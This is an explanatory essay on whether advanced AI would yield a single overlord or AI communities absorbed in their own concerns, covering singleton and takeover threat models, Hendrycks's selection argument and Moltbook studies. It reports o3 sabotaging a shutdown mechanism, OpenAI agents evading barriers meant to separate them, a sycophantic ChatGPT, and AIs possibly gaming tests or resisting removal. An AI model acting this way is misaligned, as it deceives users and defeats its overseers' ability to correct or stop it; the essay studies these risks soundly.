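# Whether AI communities would produce a single ruler or pursue their own concerns

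## What would count as an AI overlord, and what is an AI community?

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about who would hold power if AI systems came to outperform people at most tasks. Some fear an AI overlord, meaning one AI that controls humans and all other AIs without effective human consent. Others expect AI communities, meaning large numbers of AI systems that communicate and affect one another's behaviour over time. These systems might be so occupied with one another that they take little notice of people. A government worried about an overlord would watch for a single system or laboratory pulling ahead of the rest, while a government worried about communities would watch what happens when many ordinary systems interact.

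The idea of machines ruling people is older than the electronic computer. On 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by human use as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection, and concluded that people were building their own successors. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. The letter still ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, though this is hard to take as wholly serious.

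The mathematician Alan Turing returned to the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by conversing with one another. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had developed the ideas of his letter. Neither Turing nor Butler put a single machine in charge or asked whether the machines would agree among themselves.

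### Models, instances, agents and communities

A model is a trained program that turns an input into text or a decision. In practice, it is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. An instance is one running copy of a model. When ten thousand people use the same chatbot at once, ten thousand instances may be running from one set of weights.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked by a user to organise a poetry reading. It has to choose a venue, decide whom to invite and work around clashing dates, and the user approves few of these choices in advance. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes the ability to delegate tasks to other agents in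 its definition. Agents that delegate work to each other and exchange results over days or weeks could become a community. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one that formed in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and took on joint projects.

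Misalignment is an AI's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of ChatGPT whose training had rewarded responses that users liked. It flattered people to the point of encouraging dangerous ideas, which OpenAI had not intended. An instrumental goal is something, such as money, computing power or continued operation, that an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard illustration is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot do so if it is switched off, so even this simple errand gives it a reason to stay on.

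### Singletons, overlords and takeovers

The usual term for a lone power at the top is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His note *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), published in a philosophy journal in 2006, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

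Bostrom's definition of a singleton is deliberately broad. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that no other entity could threaten. Bostrom also allows it to contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. He even counts a world where nobody gives orders but all advanced individuals and cultures have come to hold the same basic values, because those values and everyone who holds them would together form an "agency" in his broad sense.

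The term "AI overlord" is narrower, because the agency has to be an AI and has to rule without effective human consent. The world republic would not count because it is not an AI. A superintelligent machine that people had knowingly put in charge and continued to accept would not count either, because it would have their consent. A machine that nobody had agreed to would still be an overlord, even if it looked after everyone well.

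To rule against opposition, an AI would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control whatever others do. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines this more exactly as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by opponents. An AI would have this advantage if it could disable every rival's weapons and data centres before their owners could react. A company whose model beats all others on every test still lacks it if rivals or a government can stop the company. How such a lead might arise depends on the speed of AI progress.

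In a takeover, AIs gain control of the future from humans, who cannot take it back. One AI could do this, but so could many, for instance if the systems that ran a country's electricity, payments and armed forces all stopped obeying instructions and no one could replace them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as "one or more" systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. If so, a community of AIs could end human control without planning to rule.

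Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN who first published his scheme in Japanese in 2018, sorts possible futures by whether a decisive advantage is attainable. In his singleton scenario, one system keeps improving itself until it gains that advantage. In the multipolar scenario, a singleton remains technically possible, but treaties, politics or the AIs' dealings with one another hold every contender back, and a shift in the balance could still produce a winner. In the ecosystem scenario, machine capability levels off before anyone can dominate, so a singleton is no longer possible. Instead, a network of interdependent agents develops, and society relies on it too heavily to switch it off, as it already does with the internet and the power grid. Takahashi adds an upper-bound scenario, in which human-designed machines never learn to operate without human instructions.

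Arnold and Dakara use "multipolar" more loosely in *Multipolar Scenarios*, applying it to any future in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, so the term also covers the ecosystem. Takahashi's distinction is worth keeping because it separates a community that could still give way to an overlord from one that could not. His reasons for expecting a ceiling are physical and computational, and he presents them as points where the future might branch, without predicting which branch it will take.

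### How many rule, and what they care about

"Singleton" and "multipolar" describe how many powers there are, but writers often confuse this with the question of what those powers would care about. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) separates the two questions by following Aristotle, who classified constitutions by the number of rulers and by whose benefit they served. In this scheme, a singleton is a philosopher-king if its developers have aligned it with human values and a tyrant if they have not. A handful of competing AI powers is an aristocracy or an oligarchy, and an ecosystem is a well-ordered polity or mob rule.

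Yet Inoue's own definitions partly undo the separation. Inoue defines the singleton as an entity that would disregard the welfare of others, and argues that mutual dependence "inevitably" brings the common good into an ecosystem's decisions. Neither claim follows from the number of rulers. Bostrom's singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and agents that depend on one another do not necessarily depend on people.

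An indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight, while a hostile one gives it negative weight. An indifferent AI might still watch people closely. Inoue, drawing on the theory of instrumental goals, expects advanced AIs to try to control humans because human behaviour makes their plans less certain, a motive that requires no ill will. Indifference could also be as harmful as hostility. *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, notes that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might destroy it on coming to power.

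The table gives a case for each combination. "Concerned" here means the AIs give human welfare some positive weight or at least take care of people.

| | Concerned with humans | Not concerned with humans |
|---|---|---|
| **One ruler** | Bostrom's friendly superintelligent machine, which might do no more than guarantee security from the background | A singleton that destroys the existing civilisation on coming to power, the possibility that LessWrong notes |
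| **Many powers** | Butler's machines, which look after people as people look after horses and dogs | Inoue's rival AI powers, which compete with one another and disregard the interests of everyone else |

Butler's machines are a difficult example of concern for humans, because they look after people out of need. Butler wrote that this need would last only until machines could reproduce without human help, and he observed that machines were already helping to make other machines. A community can therefore look after humans for reasons that later stop applying.

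### Why counting AIs is hard

To use the table, an observer must be able to tell one AI from many. This is easy with people because each has one body. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose Claude assistant, after an offer to speed up the internet connection, starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Months later the police call because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Assigning responsibility requires deciding whether the eighteen Claudes were one agent or eighteen.

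Hardware is not a usable basis for counting individual AIs because, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, a single conversation can move between machines, and a single chip can process several conversations in parallel. A more promising unit is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computation takes place. But some services switch between a standard model and a slower reasoning model partway through a conversation, which by this definition then contains two individuals. Treating the whole conversation as the individual avoids this, though it merges two different models into one.

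For legal purposes, Arbel and colleagues prefer to count agents by their goals, and they explain why using identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so a court has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and sign her property over to Betty. A court can then influence them only by treating them as one agent and punishing both.

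The same test can give different answers for a thousand instances of one model, even though their weights are identical. If they all work towards one result, share a memory and keep one another informed, they behave much like a single agent. If each has its own user and task, and they exchange messages and favours, they are a community. Without the messages, they are a thousand separate agents.

Identical weights also do not guarantee identical goals. Philosophers call a goal indexical if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Two copies of a model compete if each aims to be the one that helps the user, but they cooperate if both aim for the user to get help from either of them. Developers do not know which kind of goal their training produces.

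The evidence on this is thin. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. They may be right, but the models were also told in the same prompt that they would never run again, and that alone might explain the change.

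*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test. The experimenter tells a model that an identical deployment, with the same weights, context and objective, is running in a separate environment, and asks whether that deployment is also itself. A model that identifies with its weights or its goal should answer yes, and one that identifies only with the running instance should answer no. Whatever it answers, the model might act differently when a copy competes with it for something.

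Memory and communication complicate the count further. In Spike Jonze's film *Her*, an AI called Samantha talks to many users at once and knows how many of them she is in love with. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) contrasts her with current chatbots, whose instances are not integrated in this way. Engineers can partly integrate agents by giving them shared files and message channels, but Takahashi argues that physics limits how far this can go. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, a long time for a computer, so distant copies cannot react to new events as one. He also cites a theorem that no distributed system can simultaneously guarantee that every copy holds the same information, that every copy always responds, and that the system keeps working when a connection fails. Copies that lose contact must therefore either wait or act on information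 that may be out of date.

Takahashi concedes that a group with enough time can often work around these limits. The same set of copies might therefore act as one agent when it plans over months and as several when it has to respond within a fraction of a second. Such a group would count as one power in Bostrom's broad sense of "agency" if all the copies had the same values, even with no copy in command and no agreement to merge.

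Finally, an outside observer has to infer goals from behaviour, and Arbel and colleagues warn that two instances may act alike while pursuing different ends. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 show that the possible counts can differ widely. Roughly 1,200 agents ran on only a few models, and although each had its own task to pass, some risked failing it to gather information for the group.

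## Why do some forecasters expect AI communities to pursue their own concerns?

Forecasters have expected AIs to turn towards one another since at least the 1970s, and they give five reasons. AIs may think too fast for human company. They may have more in common with one another than with people. Most of the energy and matter they could use lies beyond the Earth. They have no inherited wish to dominate anyone. Competition may also spread the AIs that are best at looking after themselves.

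These reasons lead to different forecasts. Only similarity leads to strict indifference. Speed would leave people with a small share of the AIs' attention, which is different from indifference. Resources and selection lead to self-interested AIs, which may watch people very closely. The point about dominance only removes one motive for ruling.

### Speed

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist then at MIT, expected machines to talk mainly to one another. Pamela McCorduck recorded his forecast in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), she recalls that Fredkin also thought mature AIs would find humans dull and might keep them as pets. She sees the same idea in the film *Her*, whose AIs never rebel but grow bored with people and leave.

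If a machine thinks a million times as fast as a person, a remark that takes a person one second to say lasts the equivalent of 11.6 days for the machine. Another machine running at the same speed would reply in the equivalent of a second, so the first machine would have good reason to talk to other machines while it waits for the person. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the same calculation and concludes that people would have almost no chance against such a mind in a negotiation. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I.*, quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described this speed as a year of thinking for every 31 seconds of ordinary time.

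Present systems are far from being a million times as fast as people. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second. A chatbot that writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, a plausible speed for a commercial service, produces about 75 English words a second, which is about 30 times as fast as a person talks. At that ratio, waiting through a one-second remark would be like a person waiting half a minute, about the delay people accept when they exchange text messages. The ratio would have to double about 15 times to reach a million.

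Hendrycks bases the figure of a million on hardware. He notes that microprocessors run between a million and a billion times faster than neurons, and he uses the lower number to be cautious. But if a chip runs at a billion cycles a second and its model writes 100 tokens a second, each token takes ten million cycles. The speed of thought depends on how much computation each thought needs, and developers can use faster hardware to run larger models instead of quicker ones.

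The number of AIs might lead their communities to pursue their own concerns, even if speed alone would not. A company that runs 100,000 instances at once, each writing 30 times as fast as a person talks, produces as many words as three million people talking at once. Hendrycks adds that a person can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI might maintain thousands or millions. In a community of that size, human messages would be a tiny part of the traffic even if every AI answered them promptly.

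The best objection to the speed argument is that software can stop computing while it waits. A chatbot computes nothing while its user is typing, so for the chatbot the pause does not exist. The 11.6 days are a wait only for a machine that keeps running throughout. Slow things can also be important, as the processes geologists study are. Speed would also isolate machines from each other when they are far apart. Takahashi's 67 milliseconds, the time light needs to travel halfway round the Earth, would last almost 19 hours for a machine a million times faster than a person. Fredkin's forecast is therefore most convincing as a claim about who would talk to whom, and it suggests clusters of AIs in the same building more than one worldwide community. Whether the AIs would care about people is a separate question, and Fredkin's comparison with pet owners implies that they would take at least some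 interest.

### Similarity

Jürgen Schmidhuber makes a similar forecast, but his argument doesn't depend on machines being fast. He is a computer scientist whose laboratories in Germany and Switzerland developed long short-term memory, a type of neural network that Google used for speech recognition on Android phones. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he argued that most beings are mainly interested in beings like themselves, because similar beings share goals and so are possible partners or rivals. This is why politicians watch other politicians and frogs watch other frogs. He expects superintelligent AIs to watch each other too, and to take about as much interest in people as people take in ants.

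He meant this to be reassuring, since people are cleverer than ants and have not set out to kill them. In another interview, The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he added that you should fear someone when you share a goal and have to fight over it. He also conceded that humans have wiped out many species by accident, which suggests that indifference may not be safe.

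As the title of that interview suggests, Schmidhuber does not expect AIs to ignore people from the start. Much of his research concerns what he calls artificial curiosity. He builds agents that invent their own experiments to learn something new. Such an agent has a reason to study a subject for as long as it can still learn from it. Human civilisation would be a rich subject because the AIs came from it, and Schmidhuber expects AI scientists to be "super interested" in that origin. In his 2017 essay for *Falling Walls*, a Scientific American blog network, he wrote that some AIs would remain fascinated with life at least until they fully understood it.

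He therefore expects AIs to study people first and lose interest later. His argument doesn't determine how long the first stage would last. People keep changing, and would presumably change a good deal in response to the AIs, so the AIs might have new things to learn about them for a long time.

Similarity is also a poor guide to what living things pay attention to. Frogs pay close attention to flies and herons. People study wheat, cattle and the mosquitoes that carry malaria because human lives depend on them, though none of these are much like people. Schmidhuber's real criterion is shared goals, which dissimilar beings can have. If AIs and people both want electricity and land for data centres, then by his own reasoning the AIs should take people seriously as competitors.

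It is also unclear who would count as similar to an AI. An AI that learned from human writing and drafts contracts might have more in common with a lawyer than with an AI that steers a cargo ship. The argument implies full indifference to people only for AIs whose goals no longer overlap with human ones and that need nothing people have.

### Resources

Schmidhuber thinks AIs would need nothing from people because they could find what they need elsewhere. He wrote in the *Scientific American* essay that suitably designed robots would do well in space, which is hostile to humans, and that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects self-replicating robot factories to spread from the asteroid belt through the solar system, cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and eventually reach everywhere the speed of light allows. Once receivers are in place,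 AIs could travel between them as radio signals.

He gave the same forecast to a United Nations audience at the AI for Good summit in June 2017. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said the AI civilisation would "set its own goals" and begin expanding this century. He told the interviewer for Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber* that this was part of why he was not worried.

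Schmidhuber dismisses stories in which a single AI dominates everything. He thinks it more realistic to expect an enormous variety of AIs whose goals partly conflict and change quickly, each trying to survive in what he calls "AI ecologies". These AIs would focus much of their attention on one another, as both competitors and collaborators. Of these forecasters, Schmidhuber gives the most detailed account of AI communities with their own concerns. His account assumes that AIs will want more energy and matter than the Earth can supply, that they can build industry without human help, and that leaving Earth will be easier than taking what is already here.

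The last assumption is the weakest. The first factories, launch sites and chip plants would have to be on Earth, and while building them, the AIs would compete with people for the things they were later supposed to leave behind. People alive when the expansion began would live through only this first stage, however the next hundred thousand years went.

Schmidhuber's own picture of an AI ecology also makes a complete departure unlikely. He expects only most of the AIs to be drawn to space. Once those had gone, there would be fewer rivals for the Earth's sunlight and metals, and in an ecology where AIs adapt to every available niche, some AI would presumably move in. The abundance of space gives AIs a reason to go there, but no reason to leave the Earth's resources untouched. The resource argument implies that AIs would go wherever they benefit from going, so they would have little to do with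 people if those places were far away and a lot to do with them if they were on Earth.

### No inherited drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligent machines would have no particular wish to rule. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, written for the website Edge, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal and says the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. He traces human despots' craving for power to natural selection, which shaped the brains and hormones of one species of primate. In his view, engineers have no reason to build the same craving into a machine, just as the inventors of the car had no reason to copy everything about the horse.

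Pinker accuses people who fear AI takeovers of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He finds it telling that they rarely imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, makes a related point in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a set of excerpts published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. Bach traces the human desires for power and self-preservation to primate evolution, and concludes that the motives of AIs will, at least initially, be those of the organisations that use them.

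Bach's conclusion shows why Pinker's argument fits poorly with the others. Pinker's argument counts as much against a community with private concerns as against an ambitious overlord, because a machine that wants only what its makers put into it will not go off to talk to other machines. Anyone who accepts Pinker's premise still has to explain where an AI community's own concerns would come from.

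Pinker's critics reply that an AI does not need to enjoy power to seek it. Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to stay switched on even though it has no hormones and did not evolve. Pinker foresaw a version of this objection, in which an AI cleverly pursues one goal, such as obtaining energy, at the expense of human safety. He answered that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do for table saws, and that slow progress would give them plenty of time to correct mistakes. He wrote that human-level AI was still "the standard 15-to-25 years away", a premise that has held up poorly.

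Pinker also asked why an AI would ever want to disable its safeguards. In the Palisade tests, o3 often sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, and the agents of July 2026 got around the barriers that OpenAI had put between them. Neither case is evidence of a wish to rule, so Pinker may still be right about dominance, but both show that AIs can defeat safeguards without having a primate's psychology.

### Selection

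Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that if natural selection gave primates a desire for power, it might do something similar to machines. He starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection operates on any population that meets all three, living or not.

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AIs with different goals and abilities, because a bank, an army and a household want different things from an AI. He thinks this far likelier than one AI leaping ahead of everything else overnight.
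- **Inheritance**, which Hendrycks calls retention. Each version resembles the one before. Developers can copy a model, adjust it, or reuse its training data, and AIs can imitate one another.
- **Differential success.** Some variants spread faster than others. Companies drop weak models and copy strong ones.

The arithmetic of selection is simple when copies are exact. In the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general description of evolution, the change in the average level of a trait over one generation is then the covariance between the trait and the number of copies, divided by the average number of copies:

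Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. Suppose 1% of AIs belong to a variant that leaves 5% more copies than the rest. By the equation, the variant's share rises to about 1.05% after one generation, a change nobody would notice. But the ratio of the variant to all the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5% every generation, so the variant reaches half the population when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which takes about 94 generations. After another 94, it reaches 99%.

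How many years this lasts depends on the length of a generation. The table compares generations of six months, as when a developer releases a new model, with generations of one day, as when agents rewrite their own instructions overnight.

| Extra copies per generation | Generations from 1% to half | With a generation every six months | With a generation every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 231 years | 15 months |
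| 5% | 94 | 47 years | 3 months |
| 20% | 25 | 13 years | under 4 weeks |

Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually take minutes, and he considers which variants would have the advantage. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI never to get caught, the second AI can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal, so rivals copy it. An AI that has made itself hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

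He calls such traits selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that they help their bearer to spread at the expense of others, even if the bearer intends nothing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people to build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to understand. That AI might be doing exactly what its users asked. So selfish AIs could spread without having concerns of their own, though some of them could well have such concerns.

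Hendrycks has a further argument for why AIs would favour one another. Animals cooperate when they can expect a favour in return, and AIs could do more for each other than people could do for them. People cooperate with people but rarely with ravens. Animals also help their relatives. By the rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out, selection favours helping when

r × b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the one who receives help and c is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Between a person and an AI, r is close to zero. Between two copies of one model it is 1, so a copy should help its twin whenever the help is worth more than it costs. For models from rival companies the value is lower. Hamilton's rule therefore gives a better reason to expect families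 of copies that look after their own than one community of all AIs. Hendrycks himself points to chimpanzees, which are generous within their troop and vicious towards other troops.

The best objection to all this is that people do the copying. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by selecting for usefulness and devotion to people. Hendrycks lists usefulness first among the traits that would help an AI to spread. His main example of evolution outside biology is the web browser, where competition brought tabs and pop-up blockers that users wanted. Developers could also cancel a variant's 5% advantage by deleting only 4.8% of its copies in each generation.

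Hendrycks replies that people can delete only the harmful AIs they detect. Volkswagen built cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road, and an AI that can recognise a test could do the same. To avoid deletion, an AI only has to seem useful. He also argues that competitors will keep an effective AI even when they distrust it. Generals who expect certain defeat without autonomous weapons, for example, may accept a 10% chance of losing control of them. He adds that once AIs design their successors, people will no longer choose which traits are passed on.

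The strength of this argument depends on who chooses which AIs to copy. Almost any product meets Lewontin's three conditions, and Hendrycks accepts that the open question is how intense the selection will be. As long as people do the choosing, selection favors AIs that attend to people, whether by serving them, flattering them or making themselves hard to remove. Selection would favor AIs that ignore people only after AIs had taken over the work of building and running other AIs.

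### Would AIs have concerns of their own at all?

Apart from Pinker, these forecasters think AIs will eventually want things that nobody asked them to want. A sceptic can reply that developers train AIs to do human tasks and customers pay for the results. Someone also has to pay for the electricity and computing time that each message between agents uses, so an agent that chatted with its peers instead of booking flights would soon be replaced. The writer Nicholas Carr gave a version of this reply in his answer to the Edge question, which he posted on his blog Rough Type. He expected thinking machines to keep following their programmers' instructions. Shermer also quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who argues that if an AI did want something, people could use that to reward and punish it.

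This is a strong reply for present systems. When training goes wrong, it can make them too attentive to people, as with the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

This argument has two weaknesses, though. One is that serving people may require AIs to spend most of their time dealing with each other. A purchasing agent whose suppliers also use agents might negotiate with AIs all day and report to a human once a week. It would still be working for people, but nearly all the behaviour it had to predict and respond to would be that of other AIs.

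The other weakness is that a group can acquire aims that nobody gave it. Daniel Hillis, a computer scientist in MIRI's collection, points out that for centuries people have built governments and corporations to serve the public, and these semi-autonomous organisations have developed goals of their own anyway. Hendrycks describes how this can happen when a large body divides up its work. In 2010, as part of their assigned work, the US Department of Agriculture was urging Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency was urging them to eat less saturated fat. A community of agents that split up a task could develop its own goals in the same way, and some of the July 2026 agents did put the group's inquiry ahead of the tasks they had to pass. Conversations between agents with no assigned task provide further evidence.

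AIs' own concerns could include human welfare. Dirk Helbing, another contributor to the MIRI collection, hoped that machines would evolve better ethics than ours. Hendrycks considers this possible but unsafe to rely on. It requires that reasoning can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs will act on them. An AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might decide that humans take up too much space and energy.

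Much of the disagreement is over who pays for the computing. While people own the machines, they can stop paying for a community that does nothing for them. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, also in the MIRI collection, thinks the danger begins when an AI system can give autonomy and resources to new systems it has designed. He thinks this step is easy to guard against, because engineers limit the resources of new programs every day when they test them. Schmidhuber's factories in the asteroid belt would be well past this step, since no customer could cut off their power.

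## What do AI agents attend to when left to one another?

Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post, opened at the end of January 2026. It gave researchers their best chance yet to test whether AI communities would be inward-looking, as forecast, in a large population of agents outside a laboratory. The agents wrote a lot about being AI agents, but most paid little attention to each other.

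### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook looks like the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts in topic-based communities, comment on other agents' posts and vote them up or down. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that a person installs on a computer and connects to a language model.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The agent installs a file from the site with instructions to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of chores it runs at regular intervals. At each heartbeat, it downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The interval was about four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February. The owner confirms by email and with a post on X that the agent is theirs. Owners can also give the agent a personality through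 an identity file called SOUL.md, and can tell it what to post at any time.

People could bypass the agents. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and that the news site 404 Media found people could use it to post as any agent. Wiz also found only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 106,916 X accounts, nearly all linked to just one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those accounts had neither a profile picture nor a biography, and one person can open many such accounts. The two counts also cover different populations, since most registered agents never posted.

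The site has shrunk a great deal since its launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents between 27 January and 6 October 2026. Nearly 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week, but the weekly number later fell to less than a tenth of that. By October the site still gained about 10,000 posts a day but only a few tens of new active agents. About half of the comments were on posts that spam bots had flooded, and De Marzo and colleagues excluded these posts from their analysis.

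### What the agents wrote about

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful breakdown. It covers 361,605 posts by 47,379 agents in the site's 100 largest communities up to 18 February. Software sorted the English posts into 733 topics, and a language model then classified each topic by whom or what it was about. Only 10.4% of the topics were about AI agents themselves, but they accounted for 21.3% of posts. Another 62.9% of posts were about outside subjects such as finance or software, and the remaining 15.8% were about people or relations between people and AIs.

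Dube and colleagues also sorted 300 posts by hand, allowing more than one category per post. In this sample, 103 posts were about the agent's own work or tasks, about 120 promoted something or tried to build a following, and 105 dealt with philosophy, psychology, governance or policy.

These figures leave out most of the automated trading. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents until 28 February and found that 57.2% of their 1.04 million posts were commands for creating or trading a cryptocurrency token. More than 356,000 of these commands appeared on 9 February. The busiest day in Dube and colleagues' collection had fewer than 45,000 posts, so that collection must have missed most of that day's commands.

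| Subject of the posts | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents themselves | 21.3% | Dube and colleagues, posts sorted by topic |
| People, or relations between people and AIs | 15.8% | The same posts |
| Outside subjects | 62.9% | The same posts |
| The agent's own work or tasks | 34% | Dube and colleagues, 300 posts sorted by hand |
| Token commands | 57.2% | Feng and colleagues, all posts |

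If 57.2% of posts were token commands and 21.3% of the rest were about agents themselves, self-discussion would make up only about 9% of all posts on the site. The figure is rough because the two samples differ, but it shows how much the answer depends on which posts a researcher counts.

Agents discussed AI even in communities meant for other topics. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 863 communities with at least ten posts and found that AI and technology was the most common topic in 79.7% of them, including the one for philosophy. The travel community had no posts about travel, and the chess community had none about chess. In discussions of science, *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) identifies a topic of 2,752 posts and replies about whether agents' identity and memory persist. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes the same worry about the gap between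 sessions, along with practical posts on fixing failed logins, scheduling jobs to avoid falling dormant, and keeping memories through a reset.

The agents also posted about people, roughly three-quarters as often as they posted about agents. Li found talk of "my human", meaning the agent's owner, in 17.2% of posts during the first days. Anti-human posts, which received much more press coverage, never exceeded 0.5%.

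### Whether the agents influenced one another

Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will watch each other as possible partners and rivals. Posts about AI are not enough to show this, because an agent can write them without reading anything another agent has written. Several groups therefore tried to measure whether agents on Moltbook changed in response to one another.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) turned every post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could calculate the distance between any two posts. For each agent with at least ten posts, they first compared the earlier half of its posts with the later half. Most agents changed little, and they moved away from the site's average content as often as towards it.

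Their next test was whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts. Within a block they took the 30% of posts with the most votes and the 30% with the fewest, and checked which group the agent's next block resembled more:

progress = [d(next, low) − d(now, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(now, high)]

Here d is the distance in meaning between the averages of two sets of posts. A positive result means the agent moved away from what had been unpopular and towards what had been popular. The results clustered around zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

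Li and colleagues also compared about 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with about 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. Finally, they ranked agents each day with PageRank, which scores an agent highly if other high-scoring agents comment on its posts. Only a handful of agents stood out on any day, and these changed from day to day. They concluded that the site showed no robust socialisation.

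These tests can miss influence that doesn't change what an agent writes about, such as learning from another agent how to repair a broken login. Comparing the 20 posts before a comment with the 20 after it also requires an agent with at least 40 posts, while the average agent in the *MoltNet* data wrote seven. Li and colleagues found that the most active agents changed least, so the test may have selected the agents hardest to influence.

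Feng and colleagues measured how much agents posted instead of what they posted, and concluded that agents respond to one another's approval. They found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came later. A share above one half would suggest that approval encourages posting, and the effect was strongest among popular agents. But posts were much more likely to get attention in the site's first days. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 90% of posts received a comment before the heartbeat became more frequent on 5 February, and only 32% did afterwards. If an agent's most upvoted post came early for that reason, more of the agent's posts would come after it even if votes had no effect.

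The evidence on complaints is more convincing. When token commands spread into communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, agents wrote 886 posts about the problem, including 305 complaints. One agent objected that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of machine-readable text. These agents had evidently processed and responded to what others were posting, although the 886 posts were fewer than one in a thousand of all posts.

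The agents had little back-and-forth conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues analyzed 1.31 million posts from the first 40 days and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. On Reddit, authors take part in about 30 to 40% of their own discussions. Only 3.3% of the links between agents went both ways, compared with 22% on Twitter and 30 to 60% on Reddit. Almost two-thirds of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them.

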